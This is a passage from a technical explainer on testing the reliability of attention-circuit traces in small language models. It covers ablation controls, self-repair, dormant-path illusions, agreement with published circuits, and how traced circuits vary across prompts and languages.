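| Add C's signal | 25 | 19 | 0.998 |

Subtracting A's signal leaves the attention weight unchanged even though it lowers the first token's score by 18 points, so a large drop in score doesn't show that the edge matters. C's signal adds only 2 points to that score, but without it the head no longer prefers either token. Boosting C's signal has little effect because the weight is already close to 1, so a weak response to boosting is poor evidence against an edge into a head that already attends strongly to the token.

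ACC and ACC++ include this test in their selection of edges. Franco and Crovella describe ACC's signals as having a "provable causal relationship to attention patterns", and the calculation does guarantee that removing the whole selected set lowers the attention weight to the threshold. It doesn't guarantee that each edge in the set matters, or that the set affects the model's answer.

### A random control

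Almost any change to a network's activations has some effect, so an ablation needs a comparison. Franco and Crovella repeated their interventions on an equal number of the downstream head's singular vectors, chosen at random from those the noise rule had not selected. If intervening on these had as much effect as intervening on the signal, the choice of directions would not matter.

For attention, the selection rule biases this comparison in the signal's favour. The terms of the unselected slices largely cancel out, so a random few of them usually have little net effect on the score. The control is more informative for the logit difference, which the selection rule doesn't use.

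The control also matches the number of directions but not the size of the change. A selected direction usually carries a large term, so subtracting the signal along it may alter the vector more than subtracting the signal along a random direction. A stricter control would scale the random change to the length of Δ. Another control would subtract what an unselected upstream head wrote along the selected directions, to test whether the trace identified the right head as well as the right subspace.

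### What the SVT ablations found

Franco and Crovella ablated and boosted edges in GPT-2 small and measured the change in the logit difference on IOI prompts. With a few exceptions, ablating an edge lowered the logit difference and boosting it raised the difference. Edges with larger traced contributions generally had larger effects. This is good evidence for the second claim, because SVT doesn't use the logits to select edges, except to choose the starting heads.

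The relation between attention and performance was less regular. For edges into name mover 10.0 through the indirect object, local ablations reduced the logit difference roughly in proportion to the fall in 10.0's attention score. The effects of global ablations were generally not proportional, as expected if they also disturb other paths.

Local interventions changed the residual stream only slightly. The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after an intervention was generally above 0.999, and their length typically changed by less than 1%. Changes this small are less likely to push the model into a state it never reaches in ordinary use.

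A small change to the whole vector can be a large change for one head. If a vector of length 100 has a component of 4 along the direction a head reads, removing that component leaves a vector of length 99.92 with a cosine of 0.9992 to the original, but the head loses everything it read in that direction. If the component is close to 4 on every prompt, zero is an unusual input for the head, and the model may do worse even though the signal carried no information about this particular sentence. A tracer can avoid this by subtracting only the difference between the signal and its average over similar prompts.

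### The exception at head 9.6

Franco and Crovella got different results for name mover 9.6. Global ablation of the edges into it at the last token lowered the indirect object's logit, as expected, but local ablation raised the logit and local boosting lowered it. The local ablations did reduce 9.6's attention scores, and the further a score fell, the more the model's performance improved. They found this pattern for all the local interventions on edges into 9.6 and suggest that the head has a different role from the other name movers.

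Another explanation of the measurements is possible, because an ablation can lower a token's attention score while raising its attention weight. Suppose "Mary" and "John" have scaled scores of 3 and 2, and an ablation lowers them to 2 and 0. The weight on "Mary" then rises from 0.73 to 0.88, so the head copies more of the right name. Recording the weights on both names during the ablation would show whether this happens in head 9.6.

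Another possibility is that the two negative name movers, which write against the names they attend to, respond to what 9.6 writes and so suppress "Mary" less when 9.6 copies less of the name. Repeating the ablation with the negative name movers fixed at their ordinary outputs would test this. In either case, the sign of an edge's effect on a score doesn't determine the sign of its effect on the answer, so a trace that reports only one is incomplete.

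### Interventions on ACC++ signals

Franco and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ACC++ signals in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Ablating or boosting the signals changed IOI performance substantially in all three models, while doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects. The interventions again hardly changed the residual stream.

Most ACC++ signals use only one singular direction, so the result shows that the simpler signals still affect the answer. It also extends the evidence beyond GPT-2 small. The interventions cover only IOI, so they don't test whether edges in the circuits that Franco and colleagues traced for two other tasks have comparable effects on the model's answers.

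### When the model compensates

Removing a signal changes what later components receive, and some of them may make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. For example, when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, the backup name movers took over. Franco and Crovella cite two works on self-repair, *The Hydra Effect* by McGrath and colleagues (2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* by Rushing and Nanda (2024).

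Suppose an edge into head 9.9 normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference. When a tracer ablates it, backup heads add 0.7, so the total falls by only 0.3. The 1.0 is the edge's contribution in the ordinary run, and the 0.3 is the net effect of removing it. A tracer can measure the contribution by holding all later heads at their ordinary outputs while ablating the edge, and the net effect by letting those heads change in response.

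Layer normalisation can also compensate for an ablation, without any head changing what it does. If the ablation shortens the final vector by 5%, the normalisation scales up what remains by about 5%, so a remaining logit difference of 3 would grow by about 0.16.

Franco and Crovella claim as an advantage of SVT that it avoids self-repair by using a single ordinary run. This is true of the tracing, but testing an edge requires an intervention, which makes self-repair possible again. An ablation with little effect on the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the edge.

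### Testing edges in groups

Ablating several edges together can show how they are arranged. The table gives the expected loss in logit difference for three simple cases.

| Arrangement of two edges | Ablate the first | Ablate the second | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, with separate contributions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| In series on one path | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Interchangeable, so that either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

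Franco and Crovella found that the effects of parallel edges in their graph were often additive, while those of edges in series often weren't. In one experiment, they ablated all the outgoing edges of heads 0.9 and 0.11 in the first layer. Global ablations had a significant effect, which was larger when they ablated both heads' edges at once. Local ablations at the downstream heads had a smaller effect, which suggests that the model has other routes for the same information.

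These patterns support the graph's structure, because a list of important heads alone would not predict them. They aren't conclusive, since the softmax can produce similar patterns within a single head. If a head's weight on "Mary" is 0.99, lowering it noticeably may take two ablations, even if each removes a separate contribution.

Redundancy can extend to whole circuits. *Causal Head Gating* learns a gate for every head and classifies the head as facilitating a task, interfering with it or irrelevant to it. In Llama 3 models, it found several small sets of heads that were each sufficient for a task, and each head's role depended on the others. Testing one edge at a time in such a model could make every edge look unnecessary.

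### Dormant paths

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a test that patches a subspace can appear to succeed when the patch has changed the model's answer through a path the model doesn't normally use.

For example, suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on which name comes first, but nothing downstream reads it. Later heads read the second, but it is always 0. The activation is (1, 0) on one prompt and (−1, 0) on another, so replacing one whole activation with the other leaves the answer unchanged.

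Suppose a researcher patches only the diagonal direction w = (0.71, 0.71). The activations have components of 0.71 and −0.71 along w, so the patch adds (−1, −1) and produces (0, −1). This changes the second coordinate from 0 to −1, and later heads respond. The researcher might conclude that w carries the order of the names, even though that information did not reach the later heads through this component on either prompt. Makelov and colleagues reported such directions in an MLP of GPT-2 small on the IOI task.

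In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so a test based on it would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about what counts as an illusion. Either way, the arithmetic in the example shows that a successful patch doesn't by itself prove that a direction carries information in the ordinary run.

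Subtracting a signal isn't automatically safer than patching it. In the same example, the projection of (1, 0) onto w is (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5), which also activates the second coordinate.

In a local SVT ablation, each query-side direction u_k with nonzero strength is a combination of the columns of W_Q, so it has no component that the downstream head's query ignores. It can't mix an unread direction with a dormant one the way w does. The slices also don't interact, so the ablation removes exactly what the upstream head added to the score through the selected slices, provided the layer-normalisation scale stays fixed. Makelov and colleagues' argument therefore does little to weaken the claim that the signal affects this head's attention.

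This objection is stronger against global ablations, because other heads read other directions. In an earlier example, a head had u_1 = (0.89, 0.45), halfway between two features. If an upstream head writes only (1, 0), its projection onto u_1 is (0.8, 0.4), and subtracting this from its output leaves (0.2, −0.4). Any other head that reads the second axis now receives −0.4 where the upstream head had written nothing. Part of the fall in performance may come from this new input.

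A useful check is to compare the effect of removing the signal with the effect of removing the upstream head's entire output at the same token. If removing the signal alone does more damage, the cause may be a dormant path, or the head's output may contain components with opposite effects that normally offset each other. Agreement between local and global ablations is further reassurance.

### Agreement with published circuits

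Many papers also compare their traces with a published circuit. Franco and Crovella compared ACC's circuits with the first one reported for each model and task, and describe the performance as comparable to the baselines. Franco and colleagues repeated the comparison for ACC++ on IOI, year completion and gendered pronouns, with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning as the patching methods. They measured precision, recall and F1, which combines the other two:

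F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ACC++ matched ACC in these tests, and both produced circuits broadly consistent with those from patching. On IOI, SVT had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69, which give an F1 of 0.59, but these scores use a different set of reference heads.

This much agreement is unlikely to be chance. If SVT's reduced graph contains the three heads where the trace started, eight of its other 18 heads belong to the 2022 circuit. A random set of 18 heads from the 118 that the trace could have reached would include about two from that circuit.

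A less accurate trace can score higher if the reference circuit contains errors. Suppose the true circuit has 30 heads, and the reference contains 20 of them plus six that don't belong. A perfect trace would have a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.71. A method that reproduced the reference exactly, including its errors, would score 1 on all three.

Using the first-reported circuit as the reference prevents researchers from picking one that makes their method look good, but the first circuit reported for a task isn't necessarily the best. The IOI reference also comes from patching, so any general-purpose heads that patching missed count as errors when they appear in an ACC++ trace.

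Finally, the IOI reference combines many prompts, while ACC++ traces one at a time. If the model uses only 13 of the reference's 26 heads on a prompt, a perfect trace of that prompt has a recall of 0.5. Low recall could therefore mean that the method missed heads the model used, or that the model didn't use all the reference heads on that prompt.

Models with known circuits, such as those used by Conmy et al. and Mueller et al., avoid most of these difficulties. A method that fails on them has clearly made mistakes, although success on a constructed model doesn't guarantee success on one that developed its own mechanisms.

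### Whether an edge holds on other prompts

To test the third claim, a tracer should find edges on one set of prompts, ablate them on another, and report the results separately for each type of prompt. If an ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.2 with one order of the names and by 0 with the other, reporting only the average of 0.6 would obscure that the ablation has an effect with just one of the orders.

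Franco and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that this matters. They combined 15 wordings with the two orders of the names and generated 100 prompts for each combination, 3,000 in all. They used ACC++ to trace every prompt that a model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index).

| Model | What the circuits group by |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Order of the names, with no clear subgroups by wording |
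| Pythia-160M | Wording, with little consistent division by order |
| Gemma-2 2B | A weak tendency to divide by order, with several groups that cut across both |

In Gemma, two circuits for prompts with the same wording and order differed on average nearly as much as two circuits from anywhere in the dataset. Finer details of the prompt seem to matter more in this model, so testing an edge on new prompts from the same template may not be enough.

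The groups were more distinct when Franco and colleagues included the singular direction in each edge than when they compared only heads, or only edges without their directions.

In GPT-2 small, induction head 5.9 receives nearly the same signals with both name orders. Name mover 9.9 also appears in the typical circuit for each order, but it receives sharply different signals at the last token. A finding about which signal directs 9.9 to the name in one order therefore does not generalise to the other, even though 9.9 moves the name in both.

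Circuits in different groups can still use the same mechanism. Franco and colleagues compared typical Pythia circuits for prompts containing "working at the" and "commuting to the". Most of the closely matching signals went to the same head in both circuits but at different tokens. For example, head 3.2 received similar signals at "Marco" in one prompt and at "Jack" in the other. Pythia therefore seems to reuse much of its routing across the two groups.

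These comparisons use one typical circuit from each group, and that circuit may include signals specific to the names or objects in its prompt. Comparing several circuits from each group would show how much of a difference comes from the group rather than the particular prompt.

Tracing prompts that the model gets wrong is also useful. If an edge is just as common on those prompts as on the ones the model gets right, its presence doesn't explain the model's success. Franco and colleagues excluded failures, which makes sense for describing how the model succeeds. Differences between prompts may account for some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found in patching circuits, as Franco and colleagues suggest.

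### Other languages

Franco and colleagues extended the comparison to English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using the multilingual model mGPT and Gemma-2 2B. In mGPT, circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Spanish and Portuguese were the least clearly separated. The model appears to use some signals across languages and others only in particular ones.

They also compared the average distance between two languages' circuits with how different the languages are, according to the URIEL+ database.

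| Model | Correlation with syntactic distance | Correlation with genetic distance |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The genetic distance measures how closely two languages are related by descent. The correlations are high, but four languages give only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them. A permutation test shuffles the language labels to see how often a correlation this high arises by chance. Four labels have only 24 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042.

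English is also the only one of the four that isn't a Romance language. If its circuits differ from those of the other three, that alone could produce a high correlation. Related languages also have similar words, which a tokenizer may split into the same pieces, so some of the overlap could come from shared tokens. The agreement between two models is encouraging, but it doesn't add language pairs. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive, and supporting a general relation would require a wider range of languages.

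### A checklist for judging a trace

1. Each edge should specify the token, the input and the directions that carry the signal.
2. Tests of attention should report the weight on competing tokens as well as the traced one.
3. Local and global ablations should both appear, including any edges on which they disagree.
4. The random control should change the vector by about as much as the signal does.
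5. A weak effect on the answer should lead to a test with later heads held fixed, or with parallel edges ablated together.
6. Scores against a published circuit should leave out the starting heads and include the score of a random trace.
7. The test prompts should be new, with separate results for different wordings and orders.
8. Conclusions should name the models and tasks in which the researchers actually ablated edges.
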